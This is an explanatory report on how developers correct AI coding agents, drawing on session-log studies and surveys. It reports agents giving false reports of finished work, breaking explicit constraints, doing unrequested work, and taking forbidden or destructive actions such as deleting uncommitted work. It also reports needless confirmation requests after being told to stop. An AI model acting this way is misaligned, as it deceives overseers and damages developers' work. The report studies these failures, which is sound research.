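# Human correction of AI coding agents, and whether it can be reduced

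## What happens in a coding-agent session and where a person can step in

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI model that works through a programming task over many steps, reading and editing files and running commands. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, changes them, tries out the result and reports back. A correction is any act by which a person changes what the agent is doing or has done, from refusing a single command to sending back a finished piece of work. Corrections are common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 logged sessions, found that developers using Claude Code interrupted or objected on about half of all turns.

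With GitHub Copilot, which GitHub launched as a preview in 2021, programmers read each suggested line or two before accepting it. With the chat assistants that followed, they read a longer answer and copied over the useful part. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) observed 19 developers working with an agent inside their code editor, where they read a set of edits to the project's own files. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* described agents that run for hours, some of them overnight, and people who look only at the finished proposal.

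### The agent loop

Every coding agent is built on a language model, which can only take in text and produce text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles a long prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the developer's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any requested action, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same activity into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that these phases blend together.

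Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes an example in which a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It opens the code and the tests, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent writes a one-line report. The developer never says which files to open or which commands to run.

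Each action in that job, such as reading a file or running a command, is a tool call. A turn is one instruction from the developer plus all the work the agent does before it stops, and a session is one continuous exchange between developer and agent. The auth.ts job is one turn by this definition, but Anthropic's documentation for people who build their own agents defines a turn as one pass through the loop, which would make the job four turns. Bolin notes that a single turn, in the sense used here, can contain hundreds of tool calls.

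Even so, most turns are short. Baumann and colleagues report that the median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile 55 minutes. Agents tend to read and search early in a turn and to edit and build later. More than 45% of their tool calls are shell commands, the typed instructions programmers use to move files, run programs or record changes.

Corrections made early in a long session may be lost. The harness sends the conversation so far back to the model on every pass, and the model can take in only so much text at once. As a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a rules file, which the agent reads at the start of each session.

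### One request, from prompt to merged change

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions and published some of the exchanges that went wrong. In one, a developer working on a website's page of trending memes asked "could we paginate?", apparently wanting to split the long list into numbered pages with buttons to move between them. The agent agreed but built infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the reader scrolls down. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, and the agent replied that there was no need to navigate by hand.

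Tang and colleagues quote four messages and record no visible resolution. The account below places those messages in a complete session. The commands, test and review are illustrative and typical of such a job.

The agent's first reply already contained a two-step plan to change the part of the server that supplies the list, then update the page to handle pagination and "make it scrollable". A developer who questioned the word "scrollable" could have settled the matter in one sentence, before any code existed, but the word was easy to miss because a page with buttons can scroll too. Some tools have the developer review the plan at this point. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan but normally cannot edit the source until the developer approves it. The developer can also rewrite the plan directly or send it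 back with comments. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the tool call that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption, so developers do step in at this stage.

The agent could also have asked which kind of pagination the developer wanted. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and Anthropic says its auto mode nudges the model to keep going without asking.

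Once work starts, the developer may see permission prompts, which are requests to approve a single action before the harness carries it out. In Claude Code's Manual mode, these appear before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In this example, a prompt might show an edit that adds a scroll handler to the page. The developer could catch the mistake there, but might easily miss it, because the prompt shows only a fragment and draws attention to whether the action is safe, which it is. Many developers would now see no prompt, because interactive terminal sessions in current versions start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions and blocks risky ones. That model would have no reason to block infinite scroll on a meme page.

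A developer who is watching can interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn. In Claude Code, the Escape key cancels the running tool call, and a message typed while the agent works reaches the model as soon as the current calls finish. The cue would be the word "scroll" going by in the output. There is barely time to notice it in a 20-second turn, and few people are still watching by the end of an hour-long one. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so it can restore the old version even if the developer stops it late. It cannot undo changes to remote databases or to a live site.

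Suppose the agent next writes a test that checks whether twenty more memes appear when the reader reaches the bottom of the list. The test passes because it rests on the same reading of "paginate" as the code. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an AI produces both the code and the tests, the tests stop being independent evidence, and the developer must also check whether they capture the intent. If the developer had specified a test beforehand in which clicking "Next" brings up memes 21 to 40, it would have failed at once. The agent would have seen the failure and had a chance to fix the code without further help.

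At the end of the turn, the developer can read the diff, the list of lines added and removed. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a bug fix in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developer spots a function call that the agent changed by mistake, rejects that change and goes on to the five remaining ones. Reviewers are good at seeing wrong lines but less good at noticing missing ones, so the problem with the meme page is harder to catch. Every line in its diff may be correct, but a button is missing from the additions.

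The real developer seems to have caught the problem by opening the page in the running product and looking for a way to get to the next one. This check takes seconds and requires no knowledge of code, but it happens after the agent has done all the work. The developer's follow-up message is an example of pushback, which is a message sent after an agent's turn to correct or reject its work or report a failure in it. Checking the product also keeps the developer from relying on the agent's own report. In another of Tang and colleagues' cases, an agent declared ten out of ten tasks complete, and the developer's next message reported an error from a missing database column.

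In the example, the developer now asks for page buttons, and the agent replaces the scroll code and its test. The developer submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it is added to the shared code. A colleague reads the diff, the project's tests run automatically, and someone merges the change. If the infinite scroll had reached this stage under the title "Add pagination", the colleague would probably have approved it, because they had even less information than the agent about what the developer wanted.

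### Five levels of oversight

The table sorts these catch points by what the person looks at. In it, *specification* means a statement of what the software must do, in ordinary language or in logic. The parts of a plan that describe the software's behaviour also count.

| Level | What the person checks | What would have exposed the infinite scroll | What the person takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
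| Actions | Single tool calls, before or while they run | An edit that adds a scroll handler | That the actions add up to the right change |
| Code | The diff | No page button among the added lines | That the code behaves as it reads |
| Tests | What the tests try, and whether they pass | No test that clicks "Next" | The code itself, and every case the tests leave out |
| Specifications | The statement of what the software must do | The word "scrollable", and no mention of buttons | That the code and tests fulfil the statement |
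| Results | The running product or its output | A search for the next page | Everything out of sight, such as security and the handling of data |

People have less to read as they move up the levels. A turn with two hundred tool calls might leave them one diff of a few hundred lines, a few tests, a paragraph of specification and one web page to look at. The difference is larger if agents write more code than they need to, and evidence suggests that they do. Wang and colleagues compared agents' solutions to benchmark tasks with the human solutions, counting only tasks the agent had solved. For every model, more than 15% of the agent's solutions were over one and a half times as long as the human one.

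A person who reviews less detail relies more on whatever fills it in. Someone who approves a specification depends on the model to turn it into code and on some other check to show that the code matches. Someone who looks only at the meme page doesn't learn whether the new server code leaks private data.

Checks at the lower levels are not always more careful than checks at the upper levels. For the meme page, reading every action would have taken the most effort and revealed the least. Tang and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a developer wanted passwordless login and the agent repeatedly changed the configuration of the cloud service that held the site's user accounts. According to the developer, one of these changes destroyed existing user data. Looking at the result revealed this error too, but only after the data was gone. Only a check on the action before it ran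 could have prevented the loss. Damage that is hard to reverse is rare in the logs, at 11 of 16,118 episodes, but it is the main reason to keep some check at the level of actions, whether by a person or a program.

The right level also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent should present a web page visually, so that a person can judge it at a glance. For a program that processes data, the agent might instead write a short summary of choices such as how the program treats missing values.

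### Faults and unstated intent

Tang and colleagues distinguish what a developer explicitly asks for (instructions) from what the developer wants (intentions). The meme developer's instruction was three words long, and infinite scroll arguably satisfies it. Tang and colleagues attribute the problem to an underspecified instruction.

In another of their examples, a developer asked an agent to deploy the latest code, and the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell, the Windows command line, does not accept. The request was clear, but the agent got the command wrong, and the error message exposed the fault immediately. The developer passed the error on, but the harness could have fed it back to the model automatically. Better models should make fewer mistakes of this kind, and automatic checks can catch many of the rest.

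It is less clear how a better model would help with the meme page. It might guess that people who say "paginate" usually want page buttons, or it might ask. But the developer may not have known what they wanted until they saw the scrolling page, in which case there was no preference for a model to infer. Wang and colleagues expect such decisions to persist however capable agents become, because many are matters of taste or depend on information that only one person has. They say human effort "shifts upstream, from implementation to specification and evaluation".

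Real cases often combine a fault by the agent with a gap in the request. The meme agent also described infinite scroll as pagination and then told a puzzled developer that no navigation was necessary, which looks more like a fault than a gap in the request. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause from the logs in about 27% of episodes.

Anyone who hopes to reduce human correction therefore needs to know which corrections come from faults in the agent and which come from intent that nobody had yet stated. More capable models and automatic checks can remove the need to correct faults. A person still has to supply missing intent at some point, but how early that happens and how much reading it takes can change.

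## What developers correct, and how often

Three studies from 2026 report very different figures for corrections, mostly because they count different things. Baumann and colleagues labeled single messages in logged sessions. Tang and colleagues reconstructed whole episodes in which something went wrong. Wu, Wermke and colleagues, in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers why they step in.

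### How often developers step in

The SWE-chat sessions come from GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source software. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that records coding-agent sessions and links them to the resulting commits (saved sets of changes). By September 2026, Baumann and colleagues had data from 589 users and 707 repositories, which each store a project's code and its history. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the rates below come from those sessions.

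Developers interrupted the agent on 4.5% of prompts and pushed back on another 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. Pushback was about as common in vibe coding, where the agent writes at least 99% of the committed lines, as in sessions where developers wrote all the code themselves. It varied more with the subject of the work, reaching 74% on user interfaces, where a lot depends on taste.

Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into three kinds. In a redirection, which they call a "correction" in a narrower sense, the developer supplies missing information or points the agent another way. One developer wrote that the agent had overlooked an available data field. In a rejection, the developer refuses or undoes the work. One developer reverted changes the agent had committed and asked for a completely different approach. In a failure report, the developer tells the agent that its output doesn't work.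 After one agent announced a successful fix, the developer replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken.

Under the broad definition in the labelling instructions, "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as a redirection, although the developer may only have changed their mind about work the agent was doing correctly. A request to turn a button blue counts as ordinary progress, although the developer may equally have been reacting to a colour they disliked. The 45.7% therefore includes both agents' mistakes and cases where developers had not stated, or not yet decided, what they wanted.

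*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes instructions for a simulated developer, with broad rates of pushback meant to match real sessions. About 55% of messages should contain no pushback, 30% should correct a detail in a mostly right result, and 7% should report a failure. Rejections should be occasional. These rates are simulation settings and good only for orders of magnitude, but they make corrections of detail about four times as common as failure reports.

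A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the pushback in SWE-chat, using the whole conversation up to each message. On 100 messages also labelled by two researchers, its labels matched theirs 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time on which kind. The researchers agreed with each other on 94% and 89% of messages, so the errors come more from the model than from unclear categories. If the model mislabels pushback and ordinary messages at the same rate, the measured 45.7% corresponds to a true rate of about 43%. If nearly all its errors were false alarms, the true rate could be as low as 25%. "About half" is a fair summary of the measurement, but the labels aren't accurate enough to justify a figure with a decimal place.

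Interruptions are easier to count because the harness records them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also provides a check from a much larger population, using Claude Code's own usage data. In that data, people with around ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

People often interrupt agents for reasons other than a mistake by the agent. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Another 14% came from people who had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% came from people changing the requirements. Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but the opposite was true in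 SWE-chat.

### What goes wrong

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions. They took 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as text files, and 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat, so their study is only partly independent of Baumann's. They looked for episodes, meaning breakdowns between developer and agent that become visible when the developer objects. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and proposed 29,896 episodes, quoting evidence for each.

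A second pass by the same model removed 46% of the episodes flagged in the first. Some had been flagged for behaviour the developer never complained about, and others because the agent seemed to have skipped an action that the log might not have shown. Two people checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

Counting episodes gives a much lower rate. Command-line sessions, more than two-thirds of which come from SWE-chat, had about 5 episodes per 100 turns, against 46 pushback messages per 100 prompts in Baumann's count. One episode can include several messages of complaint. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to record only problems that materially held the developer up and to leave out doubtful cases. A change of mind should not count, because the agent has not departed from what the developer originally wanted.

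Much of the pushback, then, is steering within sessions that end reasonably well. Baumann and colleagues had a model rate the success of whole sessions from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored 50 or more.

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes by symptom, meaning the form the trouble took:

| Symptom | All episodes | Editor agents | Command-line agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken explicit constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% |
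| Misread intent | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| False report about its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Work nobody asked for | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Malformed command or tool call | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The first column adds up to about 131% because an episode can have more than one symptom. About 70% of episodes have one, and almost all the rest have two. In one episode with two symptoms, a developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the presentation's format, and the developer replied that the whole thing should be in 16:9 landscape. The agent had misread the developer's intent and done work nobody asked for. Of the episodes with unrequested work, 39% also involve misread intent.

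Broken constraints are the largest group. Some involve destructive commands, but much of the group is mundane. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop, ignored a to-do list they were supposed to reuse, and marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required. One developer wanted a minimal change to let a single database column hold empty values, but the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Tang and colleagues attribute about 5% of these episodes to a default habit that is reasonable in general but wrong for the particular developer, such as adding checks for unusual inputs to a script that was supposed to stay minimal.

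In a false report, the agent usually claims to have finished work that is partial or unverified. For example, it says that an upload or a deployment succeeded, and the developer's next message shows that it didn't. Outside the logs, 41% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they often met agents that claimed to be finished while parts were missing or broken. False reports also make the other symptoms take more work to deal with, because a developer who cannot rely on the agent's report has to check the work some other way. In 28% of false-report episodes the agent had also broken a constraint, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when the evidence showed it had not.

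Faulty code ranks fourth, though most people would expect it to rank first. In one case, a developer asked for more thorough tests of a function that interprets years. The agent misunderstood the function and added a test that failed because it expected 1961 where the function returned 1936.

A wrong diagnosis happens before the agent has written anything. When a website failed to build because of warnings in certain files, one agent told the developer the files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated settings at the hosting service. The next build failed on the same files. In 41% of wrong diagnoses, the agent settled on an explanation before looking at enough of the project.

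### Whose fault it was

The causes Tang and colleagues assigned bear more directly on whether correction can be reduced. They attributed 36% of episodes to a failure to follow a clear instruction, 15% to an underspecified request, 11% to acting before looking at enough of the project, 9% to exceeding the requested scope, 4% to losing earlier context and 2% to default habits. They could not determine a cause for 27%. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because 6% of episodes have two causes.

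Excluding undetermined episodes and those with an underspecified request leaves about 58% of all episodes, in which every assigned cause lies with the agent. On these figures, clear agent faults outnumber underspecified requests by nearly four to one, which would suggest that better models could reduce correction.

I would discount the ratio, though, for reasons internal to the study.

The cause labels are among the least certain in the data. GPT-5.4 matched the agreed human labels on 72% of a test sample, and the two people who made those labels had agreed with each other on only 65%. The biggest category covers episodes where the agent ignored a clear instruction and nothing in the log shows why, so for many broken constraints the cause label only restates what went wrong. The comparison also leaves out part of the intent that developers supply late, because a change of mind should not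 count as an episode.

Developers themselves may blame the request more often. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, one participant said of follow-up instructions, "Most of the time, it's because I didn't communicate something." A model reading the log can't detect what a developer meant to say but left out, unless the developer admits it. The true share of corrections that come from unstated intent is probably above 15%, but nobody has measured by how much.

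### The reasons developers give

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 through LinkedIn, personal referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid surveys. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. Most of the excluded responses took under 13 minutes, too fast for a survey designed to take 20 to 30. The remaining respondents lived in 25 countries, with about 64% in the United States. Half used coding agents every day, and about 52% worked on proprietary or confidential code, which the public logs do not cover.

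When asked why they intervene, 65% of respondents said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% cited a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% cited changes beyond the request. Fewer intervened because the agent was about to modify files it should not touch (35%) or run a risky or destructive command (34%). One respondent complained of spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

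Misunderstanding is the most common problem in the survey, but broken constraints are the most common in the logs. The two results are compatible because the survey counts people and the logs count episodes. Nearly everyone may have had an agent misunderstand a task at some point, while a smaller number of developers repeatedly restate the same ignored instruction. The five reasons above also don't include broken instructions as such, so respondents may have reported those cases as a wrong approach or excessive changes.

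The survey also covered when developers want an agent to pause and check in. Among the figures Wu and colleagues highlight, the highest was the 65% who wanted a pause for changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, while 57% wanted one when instructions are ambiguous. For some problems, developers who have had to intervene were more likely to want a check-in at that point. Of those who step in over misunderstood tasks, 66% wanted a pause for ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Those who step in over excessive changes more often wanted to hear when the agent departs from its plan (59% against 34%). The gap was widest for developers who step in when a job takes too much time or money, 63% of whom wanted a check-in when the agent uses more of either than expected, against 20% of the rest.

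Wu and colleagues conclude that the pauses developers want reflect the problems they have met. This holds better for misunderstandings and scope than for danger. Only about a third of respondents intervene over risky commands, and those who do were not significantly more likely to want any particular kind of pause. Yet nearly two-thirds of respondents want a pause before critical changes. A plausible explanation is that developers intervene over frequent mistakes but want to be asked first when a mistake would be serious. If an agent paused only at dangerous points, developers would still have to make most of their everyday corrections.

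### Damage and repair

Tang and colleagues classified 90.5% of episodes as only wasting the developer's time and reducing their trust, and 8.4% as causing damage that is easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Among the 1,372 episodes with actual damage, 76% affected the code the agent was working on. Another 19% affected the wider project, for example when an agent deployed the wrong page to a live site or committed work to the wrong branch (a parallel version of the code).

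Of the 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse, five affected systems outside the project and four affected the project beyond the immediate task. In most of the 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote the project's history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work.

Severity is hard to judge from a conversation, and GPT-5.4 matched the human labels on only 64% of the test sample. Tang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis of 500 sessions. It drew the line between wasted effort and reversible damage differently, but still put hard-to-reverse damage below 2%. Such damage seems to be rare, though 11 cases are too few for a precise rate.

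Only 9.3% of episodes (1,504) show a resolution within the conversation, so how most of them ended is unknown. The others did not necessarily stay broken, since developers tend to report failures but move on silently when something works. Of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.5% and corrected itself in 3.0%. In the remaining 5.5%, the developer said they were taking over.

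The 3% covers only episodes in which the developer objected. It leaves out mistakes that the agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained, so it doesn't measure how often agents fix their own mistakes overall. It does show that once a problem has reached the developer, the developer usually has to push for the repair. Self-correction is more common where the environment exposes the mistake. It accounts for about 20% of the visible resolutions of malformed commands, which tend to produce an error message at once.

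Systems that automatically help coding agents recover from misbehavior have so far reduced human intervention only slightly. In a live trial described in *Wink* (2026), one such system reduced engineers' interventions per session by 4.2%.

### Editors and the command line

Tang and colleagues compared about 12,200 sessions in code editors such as Cursor with about 8,300 on the command line, a window for typed instructions where many people use Claude Code. The median session had five developer messages on the command line and three in editors.

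As the table above shows, broken constraints make up a larger share of episodes on the command line (49%) than in editors (32%), but they occur less often per turn. The command line has about 5 episodes of any kind per 100 turns, against 13 in editors, so there are roughly 2.5 broken constraints per 100 turns on the command line and 4 in editors. Faulty code drops much more steeply, from 23% of episodes in editors to 8% on the command line, or from about 3 per 100 turns to less than 0.5.

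Part of that drop may come from how people work. In an editor, a developer sees the code change and can object to a single line. On the command line, developers more often hand over a broad task and may not comment on a small defect. When a command-line agent did damage, the damage affected the wider project in 31% of cases and outside systems in 8%, compared with 13% and 2% in editors. Deployments and calls to online services make up a larger share of command-line work than of editor work.

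The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the interface, because the two groups also differ in their agents, their tasks and the months they cover. As a check, Tang and colleagues looked only at the sessions from SpecStory. The differences were in the same direction but smaller. Faulty code, for instance, made up 12% of command-line episodes in those sessions, compared with 8% in the full set.

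### Corrections that leave no trace in the logs

According to *The Work Behind Delegation*, developers who are unhappy with a result either send the agent new instructions or fix the code by hand, which leaves no message to count. A developer who wants an agent to stop ignoring a rule has to tell it, but can correct a wrong variable name in the editor in a few seconds. Faulty code is therefore probably more common than its 18% share suggests, especially in editors. Commit data shows some of this uncounted work. In SWE-chat, only 59% of the lines agents wrote were committed, and developers had deleted most of the rest.

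Some sessions that ended badly may be missing from the dataset. If a developer abandons everything the agent did, there may be no commit for Entire.io to attach the log to, so the session is never included. Baumann and colleagues calculated how this could affect their success ratings, which average 73 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 66. At 30%, it would be 51. They don't estimate how many sessions were abandoned, and no similar calculation exists for pushback.

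Both collections consist of public projects whose developers chose to publish their conversations, so they favour early adopters and leave out company code. SWE-chat also draws heavily on one team, with about 16% of its sessions coming from Entire.io's own repository. The survey by Wu and colleagues reaches some of the developers missing from these collections, but it relies on memory. Its respondents chose from lists of reasons, which probably helped them remember. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of 73 experienced users of AI agents, found that people often failed to recall failures unprompted and remembered more when shown concrete scenarios.

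Participants in the same study judged the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice, and people who had never experienced a given failure rated it as less noticeable than people who had. Logs and surveys can't easily capture mistakes that developers don't notice, because developers neither object to them, interrupt the agent over them nor report them. If Mittal and colleagues' participants are right, counts of the mistakes developers correct underrepresent the most severe ones.

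## Stating the task: instructions, plans and clarifying questions

Correcting an agent takes the least work before it has written any code, because there is nothing to redo. At that stage the developer chooses how much of the task to hand over at once, whether to work out a plan first, and how precisely to state the constraints and what counts as done. The agent then either guesses whatever the developer left unspecified or stops to ask.

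### Whole tasks and single steps

In early 2025, Kumar and colleagues watched the 19 developers in their study work on 33 open issues (recorded bugs and feature requests) in open-source projects the developers had already contributed to. Some developers gave the agent the whole issue and asked for a solution. Others split the issue into parts and moved on only once they were satisfied with each part. Developers solved 38% of the issues they handed over whole and 83% of those they worked through step by step. The step-by-step approach took more prompts, averaging 11.0 per issue compared with 7.0.

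The gap is large, but the developers chose their own method, and the success rates cover only 29 issues (they dropped the other four for reasons unrelated to the agent). Developers working step by step also read the existing code on more of their issues (83%, compared with 60% for the rest) and more often told the agent things it could not have found in the issue or the logs. One, for example, explained that the project doesn't usually set an upper bound on a version number. Developers solved 64% of the issues where they supplied such knowledge and 29% where they didn't, so it may have contributed as much to their success as the small steps did.

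Developers also provided most of this knowledge late. They included it in 49% of their requests for new code and in 65% of their requests to improve code the agent had already written. Working in steps gives a developer more chances to remember what the agent needs to know.

The agent in this study ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so small steps probably prevent fewer errors caused by the model's lack of ability than they did then. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025), based on data collected between August and October 2025, one respondent recalled having to break tasks down quite small only a few months earlier and found the newer models surprisingly good at larger ones.

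### Planning first

Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers at work and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. Eleven of the 13 were building new features, and all eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Two of the plans had about 70 steps, but their developers never had the agent carry out more than six at a time. Across all 13 developers, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt.

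One developer wanted users to be able to score annotations in a text. The developer's prompt explained that a user would hover over an annotation, press a key from 1 to 4, and see the score in a small bubble. The developer told the agent to leave a side panel alone for now and to make sure that saving also stored the scores. The developer then listed three changes to the code, naming the functions involved, but asked for only the first, which added a field to the data format, so that the developer could check the format before anything else depended on it.

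Limits like the one on the side panel are worth writing down because agents tend to do work they weren't asked to do. In the sessions Kumar and colleagues studied, the agent changed code after 38% of the prompts in which the user had not asked for a code change.

The survey answers point the same way. Of 99 respondents, 28 described agents as suitable for carrying out well-defined plans and two as unsuitable. None described them as suitable for vague or open-ended tasks and seven described them as unsuitable, even though Huang and colleagues had recruited through AI-related projects on GitHub and expected respondents to be enthusiasts. These counts are small, and they come from the researchers' reading of free-text answers.

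A good statement of what counts as done is often a few examples. *SWE-INTERACT*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) by Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), includes a task to write a function that reads durations. The task's scoring guide lists cases: the input "60" should give 60000, "1m1s" should give 61000, and "-1" should give -1. A developer who included these three examples in the request would have made clear that a bare number means seconds, the output is in milliseconds, and invalid input returns a number instead of an error message.

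Some requirements concern how the agent works and can't be seen in the code. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt recorded coding sessions as test tasks and scored the code from the original sessions against the users' goals. About 35% of the unmet goals were of this type, such as finding the root cause before editing anything or explaining the change afterwards. A developer who cares about these requirements has to ask for them and look beyond the diff to see whether the agent complied.

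An agent can also draft the plan, but the quality varies a great deal. Raghavendra and colleagues gave agents a short, vague description of each task and had a language model score their plans against a hidden list of requirements. Some of the best models covered more than 80% of the list before receiving any more information, because they could infer much of it from the existing code. On one task, matching imported authors to existing records in the book catalogue Open Library, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100. Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan, which had little on merging records or handling conflicts between them, scored 19. A developer could see the difference by reading the plans for a few minutes.

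Even so, nearly every model's first version of the code scored lower than its plan. Part of the drop comes from lenient scoring of plans, and part from requirements that the agents missed when writing the code. A developer who has approved a good plan still needs some way to check whether the agent followed it.

### When to ask and when to assume

Any request leaves some choices open. For each one, the agent should ask if the chance of a wrong guess (*p*) times the cost of rework (*R*) exceeds the cost of the question (*C*):

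*p* × *R* > *C*

Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess means 20 minutes of rework. Guessing then leads to 6 minutes of rework on average, so a question that takes 2 minutes to read and answer saves 4. The break-even chance of a wrong guess is *C*/*R*, or 10%. If the agent is 95% sure, guessing leads to only 1 minute of rework on average, so it should go ahead without asking.

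The calculation assumes that the answer resolves the uncertainty. If the question only lowers the chance of error from 30% to 20%, it takes 2 minutes and saves only 2 on average. If the developer has no preference until they see something, as may have been true of the meme page, showing them a rough version is better than asking in words.

All three quantities have to be measured in the same unit, usually the developer's time. If an agent spends twenty minutes redoing work in the background, the developer might spend only three minutes spotting the mistake and explaining it, which makes guessing more attractive. A question that takes ten seconds to answer can delay the work by a whole night if the agent asks it at midnight and then stops. An agent that will run unattended should therefore ask its questions at the start. If others come up later, it can often write down its assumption, carry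 on, and put the assumption at the top of its final report.

When a mistake would be hard to undo, asking a question is justified even if the agent is nearly certain. A 1% chance of deleting data that would take two working days to restore means an average loss of almost 10 minutes.

A wrong guess also leaves more work to redo the longer the agent builds on it. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. In half of them, the agent had made the decisive mistake by step 7. The runs became unrecoverable around step 12, but the first visible sign of failure appeared only around step 16, so someone watching for trouble would typically have noticed it too late.

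Before asking a question, the agent can look for the answer in the project's code, which may show which library the team uses or how its other pages handle long lists. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a system that first grades how well an issue is specified. It starts repairing clear issues immediately, but searches the project for missing context when an issue is ambiguous. The system solved more issues than the alternatives running on the same models. Searching lowers *p* without using any of the developer's time, so the questions worth asking are mostly about things the project doesn't contain, such as preferences, priorities, passwords and future plans.

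### How often agents ask

The two large measurements of Claude Code differ on whether the agent asks questions more often than people interrupt it. In Anthropic's data it does, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. In SWE-chat, the agent asks less often than people interrupt it. It asks in about 3% of turns regardless of how much of the code it wrote, a rate that Baumann and colleagues call surprising.

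The two teams report similar interruption rates but disagree about how often the agent asks questions, most likely because they count questions differently. Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which shows the developer a short list of options. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only uses of this tool. Their logs contain 8,601 uses and 229,000 prompts, roughly what a rate of 3% to 4% would produce. If the agent ends its turn by typing "Should I also update the tests?", the developer still has to answer, but the question would not count. Anthropic had Claude judge why the agent stopped, which could capture both kinds of question.

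The reasons Anthropic gives for agents stopping are also broad. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to request credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

The mix of tasks explains some of the rest. Anthropic's highest rates come from the hardest tasks, while the SWE-chat average includes many small jobs, such as recording changes or explaining existing code. Within SWE-chat, the agent asked questions on 6.8% of turns when developers wanted code written or restructured, and on 2.7% when they wanted code explained or tested. The populations also differ. Anthropic's data cover all users up to early 2026, while SWE-chat covers open-source volunteers. Auto mode is a less promising explanation, because it became the default only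 in August and the SWE-chat rates stayed fairly stable from January to September.

Asking more questions isn't necessarily better. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask things it doesn't need to know. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the agent ended 62% of its responses by suggesting a follow-up, and developers took up only 7% of these suggestions. Most were generic, and many proposed moving on while the current code still needed fixing. The suggestions that got a reply tended to be specific, like an offer to remove some hand-written tracking code and let an existing component handle double-clicks. Requests for confirmation are worse when the developer has already told the agent to stop making them, as in some of Tang and colleagues' episodes. The agent is then very unlikely to guess wrong, so asking only takes up the developer's time.

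### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers cannot tell from logs what would have happened if the agent had asked a better question, so they run the same task repeatedly with a simulated user, a second language model that knows the full requirements and answers the agent's messages. Earlier benchmarks, including *Ambig-SWE* (2025) and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), mostly start from a fairly complete request with particular details missing. Raghavendra and colleagues argue that such requests make the test too easy, because real developers often begin with a much vaguer one.

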